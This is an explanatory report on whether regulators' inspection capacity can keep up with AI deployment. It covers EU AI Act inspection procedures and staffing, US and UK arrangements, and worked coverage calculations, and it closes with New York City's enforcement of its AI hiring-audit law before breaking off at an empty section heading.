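# Can regulators' inspection capacity keep pace with the volume of AI deployment?

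## What does it mean to inspect an AI system, and whose job is it?

In an artificial intelligence (AI) inspection, a public authority checks whether an organisation or its AI system complies with the law. Inspectors may read documents, test the system or visit the company. Governments have long inspected food, factories, banks and medicines, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act sets detailed rules for inspecting AI. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and sets duties to match. How fully authorities can enforce such a law depends on their inspection capacity, which is the number of adequately thorough inspections they can complete in a year with their staff, money, powers and tools. Companies and public bodies are adopting AI faster than authorities are hiring people able to examine it.

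Suppose that 5,000 employers use a company's program to read job applications and rank the applicants, and that the responsible authority has six people who can test such software, who must also watch over tools for exam scoring and much else. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, a category of sensitive uses and regulated products for which the Act lays down detailed requirements. Under the Act, the company that develops the tool and puts it on the market is the provider, and each employer that uses it is a deployer.

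### One inspection, step by step

Assume that the requirements for high-risk systems already apply to this tool. (In December 2026 they do not yet.)

The authority must first learn that the tool exists. Providers have to enter high-risk systems in an EU database. Some providers will conclude that their system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the category. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, still requires them to register it, in less detail than before, and to keep their reasoning on file. Private employers do not have to register their use, so an inspector can use the database to find the seller but not the 5,000 buyers. If a provider fails to register, the authority has to rely on complaints, incident reports or the press to learn of the tool.

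The next step is to inspect the documents. Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give the authority full access, remotely if appropriate, to the technical documentation and the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. A generalist can see that a test report is missing, but it takes a statistician or a machine-learning engineer to see that a report compared the wrong groups of applicants.

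Testing needs the same people. An inspector might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or in a gap between jobs, and compare the rankings. EU product law lets an authority obtain a sample under a cover identity, and for AI it may do so remotely. The authority can get source code only after it has used up the other tests and checks or found them insufficient. It must also give reasons for the request and need the code to assess the system against the Act's requirements. An authority without testers will therefore struggle to get the code as well, because it cannot easily show that testing fell short. If the tool runs on another company's AI model, that company may hold the information the inspector needs. A recital in the Act's preamble allows a national authority that cannot get this information to ask the European Commission's AI Office for help (Springlex,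 2024).

Then someone has to judge the result against the rule. Suppose the tool ranks the application with a foreign-sounding name lower in 6% of pairs. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an examination of the data for bias, but it sets no figure for deciding whether 6% passes. Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail, but the European Parliament and Council cite their late arrival as a reason for amending the Act. Until the standards arrive, this step requires someone who understands both the test and the law.

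The company has a right to answer before the authority acts, and a large company's answer will be long. If the authority still finds a breach, *Article 79* in the European Commission's edition gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority restricts or bans the system on its national market and notifies the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable steps in their own markets. One thorough inspection can therefore serve 27 countries, which matters a good deal for a small inspectorate. The authority can also fine the provider, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches.

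Last, someone has to check the fix. The provider will describe what it changed, but only repeating the paired test shows whether the rankings changed too, and that takes more of the testers' time.

Legal and administrative staff can handle the hearing, the order and much of the correspondence, but the six specialists have to do the technical reading, the testing and the retest. If one inspection takes ten weeks of one specialist's time and each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the authority can complete about 26 inspections a year, however many lawyers it employs.

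### What counts as one thing to inspect

Whether 26 inspections a year is many or few depends on what the authority counts. In a hypothetical national market, 40 providers sell 50 hiring tools to 20,000 employers, and all the tools run on four underlying AI models. The table shows the coverage rate for each kind of target, which is the share the authority could inspect in a year if it used all 26 inspections on that kind. For simplicity, the table treats all inspections as equally long, although a thorough study of a large model would take far more than ten weeks.

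| Unit | Number | Coverage with 26 inspections | What the inspection can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 100% | The data, instructions and settings that each tool adds |
| System | 50 | 52% | How employers use the rankings |
| Provider | 40 | 65% | A fault in a product the inspectors did not sample |
| Deployer | 20,000 | 0.13% | Almost everything at the other employers |

An authority could truthfully report 65% or 0.13% for the same amount of work. Inspecting high in the chain is far more efficient for some faults, since a bias in the model may reach every tool that runs on it. But other violations occur only at the bottom of the chain. For example, an employer may reject everyone below a cut-off score without human review, and no test of the model or the tool will reveal that.

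The number of providers can also change, because a deployer legally becomes one if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use, according to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV screener therefore becomes another provider for the authority to oversee, probably without knowing it.

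### Before sale and after

Under *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition, providers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring and credit, assess their own compliance. A notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to check products before sale, assesses certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the provider has not fully applied the official standards. It also assesses products such as medical devices where the law on those products already requires it. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. A public inspector may therefore be the first independent person to examine a hiring tool, after thousands of employers have started using it.

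After an AI system is sold, an authority can choose its own inspection targets or wait for complaints. The European Commission, in *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, expects complaints to make an essential contribution to enforcement, and any person or organisation may file one. Collecting them takes the authority little effort. But complaints can miss faults in hiring programs, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection, often has no idea how the program ranked anyone else, and so has little basis for a complaint. Proactive inspections can find such faults, but they also use scarce hours on companies that turn out to be compliant. EU product law requires authorities to carry out checks on an adequate scale and lets them decide how many.

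### How long an inspection stays valid

An inspector examines one version of a tool, but the provider may later retrain it, replace its underlying model or rewrite the model's instructions. A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, but for a hiring tool the provider again does this check itself. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. Smaller updates can add up without anyone outside the company re-examining the tool.

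AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, make the problem worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and a clear division of roles between the humans involved. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because they adapt as they go and draw on outside tools. The paper describes how Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first attempt lost money, but an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. These were informal trials with models that developers have since surpassed, and they don't measure how often agents fail. They do show that an inspector who had tested the agent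 at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would perform at the *Journal*.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents. Inspecting each system more often reduces the number a regulator can cover. A regulator that carries out 26 inspections a year can keep 52 systems under current review if each inspection stays informative for two years, but only 13 if it stays informative for six months.

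### Who inspects in the EU

In the EU, who inspects an AI system depends partly on who built the model it runs on. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, sole responsibility for supervising many of the systems built on those models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and serve as the base for many systems. The Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The same-company rule has exceptions, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

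If the seller of the hiring tool trained its own general-purpose model, the AI Office inspects the tool. If the seller uses someone else's model, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems once they are on the market, inspects it instead. In both cases national authorities supervise the employers, except those in the provider's own group, and the Commission alone supervises the model. One applicant's complaint could therefore involve two or three regulators. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

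Each country may also divide the national work among several bodies. Financial supervisors normally cover AI in banking and insurance, product authorities cover AI in the products they already oversee, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies cover sensitive areas such as policing and migration. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

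The AI Office has strong powers on paper. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises, copy and seal records, question staff, bring in outside experts and ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf. It can close a case early by making a company's promises binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Lawmakers added that the Office must have "adequate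 resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but did not specify how many staff it should have.

Most of the rules that inspectors would spend their time enforcing have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the new dates.

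| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August |
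| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The lawmakers cited the late establishment of the national authorities as one reason for the delay, so a shortage of inspectors has already changed what there is to inspect. The grace period may matter more than the dates. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its date stays outside the requirements until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling copies of the same design. If our hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027, its provider could sell it to another 5,000 customers in 2029 without having to give the inspector any of the high-risk documentation, although the bans would still apply.

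### Who inspects in the US and the UK

The United States has no general AI inspectorate. Federal agencies apply existing law within their sectors. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination in hiring, the Food and Drug Administration handles medical devices, and bank supervisors examine how lenders use models. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy, usually by investigating particular companies after something has gone wrong. At the state level, Illinois civil rights law has expressly covered AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and California requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. It has the technical staff an inspectorate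 would need, but it cannot fine a company or order a change on its own authority.

Britain also relies on existing regulators. For the hiring tool, the data protection regulator could examine how employers handle applicants' personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could look into discrimination. Financial, medical and communications regulators oversee AI in their own fields. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable models but has no enforcement powers. In both countries, then, much of the government's expertise in testing advanced AI is outside the bodies that can punish violations.

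### Three meanings of keeping pace

Keeping pace with AI deployment may mean different things. The simplest is inspecting a constant share of systems. If an authority inspects 100 of 1,000 systems this year and the number of systems doubles, it must inspect 200 to stay at 10%. Its capacity has to grow as fast as deployment unless each inspection takes fewer resources.

Deterrence is compliance that comes from the expectation of being caught and punished. In theory, a regulator can maintain it without hiring more inspectors, even if each company's chance of inspection falls, by raising fines. A company with a 10% chance of inspection, a 50% chance that inspectors find its violation and a €2 million fine faces an expected penalty of €100,000. If its chance of inspection falls to 5%, doubling the fine to €4 million keeps the expected penalty the same. This works only if companies respond to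 the expected penalty and the authority can collect the fine.

The last meaning, constant harm prevented, is that inspection prevents as large a share of the harm from AI as it did before. Whether it does depends on which systems the authority inspects. If the 1,000 new systems mostly schedule meetings, 100 well-chosen inspections may be enough, but even 200 may be too few if the systems decide who gets a job or a loan. Inspectors also measure non-compliance, which is not the same as harm. *Article 82* in the European Commission's edition requires an authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still dangerous to order the company to remove the danger, so AI could still cause harm even if every system on the market passed inspection.

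## How many AI systems are there to inspect, and how many inspectors?

None of the European Union, the United States or Britain has a full count of the AI systems its regulators oversee. Staffing figures are better, but they often combine people who test AI with those who write guidance or fund research. The available numbers still allow a rough estimate of how much an inspectorate can cover, and they show which unknowns matter most.

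### The AI Office

In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36 in late July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 27 September that gave about 40.

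The figure of 140 overstates the number of inspectors. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, and four of them work on subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and health. Enforcement falls mainly to the safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit.

The Office has also grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff, as Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported. Around the end of that year Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The Office seems to have reached its planned opening size about two years late. It competes for staff with better-funded bodies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two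 people had left in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million, compared with the Office's €46.5 million.

The safety unit mostly deals with general-purpose models, but the Office now also supervises many of the systems built on them. When the Commission proposed this change in November 2025, it estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It planned to move 15 from other work in the Office and add 38. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. If all 38 are additional to the June figure, the Office will have about 180 staff.

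Five of the 53 will not inspect anything. The Commission assigned three to a sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and two to IT tools. The other 48 must carry out inspections, supervise tests in real-world conditions, deal with incidents and complaints, and prepare penalties. The proposal also made the Office responsible for assessing any system in its remit that an outside body must check before it goes on sale. Most of the posts are for contract staff, budgeted at roughly €100,000 each in 2027, and a few are for experts on loan from national governments. The Commission acknowledges in the proposal that those governments have trouble finding specialists for their own authorities.

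The Commission did not say how many systems these 53 people would supervise. It called the range "vast" and listed the number of systems as an indicator to monitor, but gave no starting value. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 53 people are enough, and the Commission may not know either.

The Commission's earlier staffing forecast was much too low. In the financial annex to its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024), it forecast 10 full-time equivalent staff at EU level. Five would work at the Commission, largely on meetings, reports and relations with national authorities, and five for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The forecast was too low partly because the proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models.

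Eight safety think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article. Voss argued that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people.

### National authorities in the EU

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems and nearly all deployers, but much less is public about their staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and an authority to approve notified bodies, as the Act requires. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, drafted a law or announced a plan, and six had appointed neither. Germany and Poland both had bills before parliament in June, so the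 number has probably risen since.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger figure because it counts every body that could have a role, including the existing inspectorates for toys, lifts, machinery and dozens of other product types. The list includes Greece's recycling agency and the regional inspectorate for economic activities in Madeira. Probably few of these bodies have anyone who knows how to test a machine-learning model, so they may well have fewer than 2,000 AI inspectors in total.

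The only EU-wide figure for staff is a forecast from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. It expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time equivalent staff, depending on what the country already had. Across 27 countries, that is between 27 and 675 full-time equivalents. The Act requires governments to report on their authorities' money and staff, and the Commission has written to at least one member state to remind it to send its report. If the Commission published all the reports together, anyone could count the actual staff instead of relying on the forecast.

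In July 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, surveyed nine Irish bodies that were to receive powers under the Act to protect fundamental rights. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources, and the government had told some of them that it did not intend to provide any, according to Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025). The powers were not due to start for another year, so the money may have come later. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems, but the market surveillance authorities are responsible for the main inspection work.

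The European Data Protection Supervisor received additional money. Its head told members of the European Parliament that it had set up a separate AI Act unit, staffed by officers from its other units and new recruits (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). Such transfers can easily make staffing figures misleading, because an officer who moves from data protection to AI increases the number of AI inspectors by leaving another inspectorate with one fewer.

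### The United States and Britain

The US centre that tests advanced models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has lost staff and has no permanent leader. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, and the centre spent nothing on computing, $10 million would pay for 40 people, about as many as the AI Office has in its safety unit. Agencies that can punish companies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, pay for AI cases out of their own general funds.

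At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called resources the greatest hurdle when regulators spoke to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. Her commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounts to a 35% cut. That budget has to cover all its work on equality and human rights, of which AI is a small part. The regulators told the committee that they already had most of the legal powers they needed against discrimination by AI, but with so little money, much of their enforcement comes after problems appear. A regulator that asks Parliament for money has an obvious reason to stress the shortage, but the frozen budget is public record.

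If the US centre's $10 million is an eighth of the AI Security Institute's budget, the institute receives about $80 million a year. The equality commission, the regulator responsible for discrimination, has a total budget of £17.1 million, or about $23 million. On these figures, Britain spends more than three times as much on the institute, which tests models but cannot fine anyone, as on the commission.

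### Counting the systems

Business surveys give the broadest measure of AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. The EU has roughly 1.5 million firms of that size, so about 300,000 of them used AI. In the United States, AI use rose from under 4% of firms in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The American figure is lower partly because the bureau includes the smallest firms and asked only about AI used to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Both rates are probably higher now.

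These surveys count firms that use AI, but an inspector needs to know how many systems there are. A manufacturer with 200 models and a shop with one chatbot each count as one user, while a hiring tool with 5,000 customers can be counted 5,000 times. Managers may also not know about AI that their staff use informally or that a supplier has added to ordinary office software. Eurostat's survey leaves out banks, insurers, schools, hospitals and public administration, which is a serious gap because many of the Act's high-risk uses are in those places.

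Only some systems are high-risk, and estimates of the share vary widely. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment assumed 5% to 15% of AI applications. In 2023 appliedAI, a German industry initiative, reviewed 106 systems used in companies and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk under the draft law. It could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share in that sample could be between 18% and 58%, and the sample did not represent the whole market. These percentages can't be applied directly to the 300,000 firms because they are shares of systems. A firm might use 30 systems of which one is high-risk, or only one system, which is high-risk.

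The EU's database of high-risk AI systems should eventually provide a better count. But the high-risk requirements do not start to apply until December 2027, so the database cannot yet show how many such systems are on the market. Even a complete database would leave out most deployers.

Governments know more about their own systems. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 AI uses in the inventory they first published in December 2024, over twice as many as the year before, though some of the growth may reflect better reporting. They marked 227 of these uses as affecting people's rights or safety, with each agency deciding for itself which uses to mark. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

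The European Data Protection Supervisor tried something similar before it began to inspect. It asked the EU's institutions to report potentially high-risk systems, and found the most in security and justice and in employment, as Wiewiórowski told the parliamentarians. The exercise was voluntary, so it will have missed some. But the Supervisor used the answers to choose its priorities and decide which technical skills it needed, so even an incomplete list was useful. The task was easier for the Supervisor because it oversees a limited number of public bodies that it already knew, whereas a national authority would have to ask every employer, school, lender and hospital in the country.

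Any total also depends heavily on what counts as one system, and people disagree about that. A company may sell the same program in ten configurations, or combine five models in one product. An employee can now set up an AI agent in an afternoon and delete it a week later, so a census would be out of date before the authority finished it.

### From staff to inspections

With a staff figure and some assumptions, one can calculate an authority's inspection capacity:

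inspections per year = staff × share of time spent inspecting × working hours per year ÷ hours per inspection

Dividing the result by the number of systems in scope gives the coverage rate.

This example takes its figure of 53 staff from the Commission's estimate and assumes every other number. Suppose the staff spend half their time on inspections and the rest on guidance, meetings, complaints, training and court cases. If each works 1,600 hours a year and an inspection takes 200 hours, they have 53 × 0.5 × 1,600 = 42,400 hours for inspections, enough for 212 a year. With 2,000 systems in scope, they could inspect 10.6% of them each year. At that rate, the average system is inspected about once every nine years, and most providers will have replaced it several times by then.

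The next table varies one assumption at a time. The ranges are also assumptions, chosen to reflect how uncertain each number is. The low staff figure leaves out the five people assigned to the sandbox and the IT tools, and the high figure doubles the Commission's estimate.

| Assumption | Less favourable | More favourable | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 48 | 106 | 9.6% to 21.2% |
| Share of time spent inspecting | 25% | 75% | 5.3% to 15.9% |
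| Working hours per year | 1,400 | 1,700 | 9.3% to 11.3% |
| Hours per inspection | 1,000 | 40 | 2.1% to 53% |
| Systems in scope | 20,000 | 500 | 1.1% to 42.4% |

Doubling the staff, which would be a major political victory for any regulator, raises coverage from about one system in nine to one in five. Changes in the number of systems or the length of an inspection can each affect coverage much more, but these are the two figures we know least about. Debates about capacity tend to focus on headcount because that figure is public.

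An authority can reach more systems by shortening its inspections. With a 40-hour check of the paperwork, the same 53 people could cover more than half of the 2,000 systems each year, but they would miss more of the violations in each system. Suppose a 200-hour inspection has a 60% chance of finding a violation that is there, and a 40-hour check has a 10% chance. If violations are spread evenly across systems, the long inspections find about 6.4% of all violations in a year and the short checks find 5.3%, even though the short checks reach five times as many systems. If the short checks had a 20% chance, they would find 10.6%. To choose between the two, an authority would have to measure how much its short checks miss, for instance by following up a sample of them with full inspections.

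Raising the share of time inspectors spend inspecting from 50% to 75% adds as many inspections as hiring 26 more people, so that share deserves more attention than it gets. An authority can achieve some of this increase by giving inspectors administrative support. But a new authority has to write guidance and train its staff first, and a single lawsuit from a large company can occupy several people for months, so the share may well be below half in the early years.

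### When systems multiply faster than staff

Now suppose that the number of systems doubles every year while staff grow by 10% a year, and that nothing else changes.

| Year | Staff | Inspections | Systems | Coverage rate | Average gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53 | 212 | 2,000 | 10.6% | 9 years |
| 1 | 58 | 233 | 4,000 | 5.8% | 17 years |
| 2 | 64 | 257 | 8,000 | 3.2% | 31 years |
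| 3 | 71 | 282 | 16,000 | 1.8% | 57 years |
| 4 | 78 | 310 | 32,000 | 1.0% | 103 years |
| 5 | 85 | 341 | 64,000 | 0.5% | 187 years |

The authority carries out 61% more inspections in the fifth year than at the start, but the share of AI systems it inspects has fallen by 95%. To keep that share at its initial 10.6%, it would need almost 1,700 staff instead of 85, or its 85 staff would have to spend about 10 hours on each inspection instead of 200.

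Both growth rates are debatable. The AI Office grew from about 85 staff to more than 140 in roughly a year and a half, or close to 40% a year. The think tanks' target of 160 enforcement staff by 2030 would require about 45% a year. If the 53 grew by 40% a year while systems doubled, coverage after five years would be 1.8% rather than 0.5%, which is still a steep fall. Few public bodies sustain such growth for long, and the Office achieved it from a small base after a late start.

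The assumption that the number of systems doubles each year may be too pessimistic. The share of EU firms using AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. If systems in scope also grew by 50% a year, and staff by 10%, coverage after five years would be 2.2%. If staff grew by 40% a year instead, coverage would be 7.5%, and the authority would nearly be keeping pace. But firms that already use AI tend to add more of it, so the number of systems probably grows faster than the number of firms using them. The US federal AI inventory more than doubled in a year.

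In the long run, the gap between the two growth rates matters more than any number in the formula. If the number of systems doubles annually, an authority that doubles its staff once gains only a year. Any other one-time improvement, such as a better report template, also brings only a temporary gain. A later section covers how other inspectorates have paid for staff growth, including through fees on the companies they inspect.

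### A dozen developers and hundreds of thousands of users

Averages hide a large difference between the top and the bottom of the AI supply chain. Suppose that a dozen companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and that the 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit spend half their time examining them. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, each company would receive 2,400 hours of attention, equivalent to one and a half people working full time. If each company released four major models a year, the unit could examine every model for 600 hours, three times as long as in the worked example.

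The AI Office also knows who these companies are, so it did not have to search the market for model providers before sending the August requests for information that Mätzler describes. Inspections could still be inadequate at 100% coverage, because six hundred hours may be too few for a model that can do thousands of different tasks, and the developer will always have more people who understand it. The unit would also have to oversee the smaller providers of general-purpose models, which are more numerous. But for the large developers, more staff would allow deeper inspections, since the unit can already reach all of them.

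The same calculation gives a very different answer for deployers. Roughly 300,000 EU firms used AI in 2025. Suppose national authorities had 675 staff, the top of the Commission's 2021 range. If these inspectors also spent half their time on 200-hour inspections, and inspected only deployers, they could carry out 2,700 inspections a year. That would cover 0.9% of the firms, or each firm about once every 111 years. With 27 staff, the bottom of the range, they could inspect 108 firms a year, or each firm once in almost 2,800 years.

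Many of those firms use AI only for translation or marketing, so inspectors have little reason to visit them. If one in ten used a high-risk system, there would be 30,000 firms to inspect, and 675 inspectors could reach 9% of them a year. Checking a deployer might also take far less than 200 hours, because the inspector doesn't have to study how the developer built the system. At 20 hours per check, the 675 inspectors could visit 27,000 firms a year, or 90% of the high-risk group. But every country would have to staff its authority at the top of the old forecast, and the inspectors would have no time left for the providers whose systems these firms use. They would also need to know which 30,000 firms to visit, and no register will list the private ones.

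## What have the first attempts to enforce AI rules shown?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city has tried to enforce it with a small office and no register of the deployers, whose number is large but unknown. State auditors later rechecked part of the city's work, so we know some of what its inspectors missed as well as what they found.

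### What New York's inspectors missed

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to screen people for a job or a promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor measure the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators traditionally treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can still comply by meeting the audit, publication and notice requirements.

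Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. It also points out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and mostly waited for complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The New York State Comptroller published an audit of those two years in December 2025. Auditors called the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).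 One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

The department also reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city's detection probability was about 6%, lower than the 10% that the earlier worked example assumed for a quick check of the paperwork. However, nobody has tested the 17 potential violations in a hearing.

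A larger gap was that the review could not have caught an employer that used a hiring tool without publishing an audit. All 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so every company in the sample had made some effort to comply.

The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Limited resources may explain why it reviewed only 32 companies, but they don't explain the quality of the reviews. The auditors found that staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had technical experts available. If a careful review takes 20 hours, all 32 would have taken 640 hours, or 40% of one person's working year, which the city could have staffed.

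### 391 employers and no way to tell who broke the law

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the results and asked employers to correct any errors, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city at the time. Among those, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices, so a lack of openings does not fully explain the low rates.

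The study shows why nobody can conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law may therefore cover only one of two employers that use the same software with the same settings. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use of the tool, and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

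An employer without a published audit might therefore have no hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept a bad result private. The study calls this "null compliance", where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because an impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

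Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) later searched for every public audit from the law's first 16 months and found 116. They had to search because the city keeps no central collection. Requiring employers to send each audit to the department would have spared its staff that search and cost employers almost nothing.

More inspectors would have helped with some of these problems. They could have read more audits, read them better, and asked large employers directly how they used their software. It is less clear how far the department could have forced employers to answer. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors considered proactive enforcement permitted but rarely used. The review of 32 companies supports the auditors, since the department took the names from publications rather than from complaints.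 But anyone can read a published audit, and an employer that has published nothing can dispute whether the law applies to it.

That dispute comes from the law's design. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show how much weight each employer's managers gave a score. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says that as long as human managers play the predominant role, the employer can say that the law does not cover it. Lawmakers narrowed the scope late in the drafting, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. They could have kept the narrow definition and still given inspectors a list to check by requiring employers to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt. The EU has such a duty for providers but not for private deployers.

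After the audit, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technologists and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and that the mayor has given it more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. If the number of published audits stays low despite these changes, the definition will be a more likely cause than staffing.

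### The AI Office's first four months

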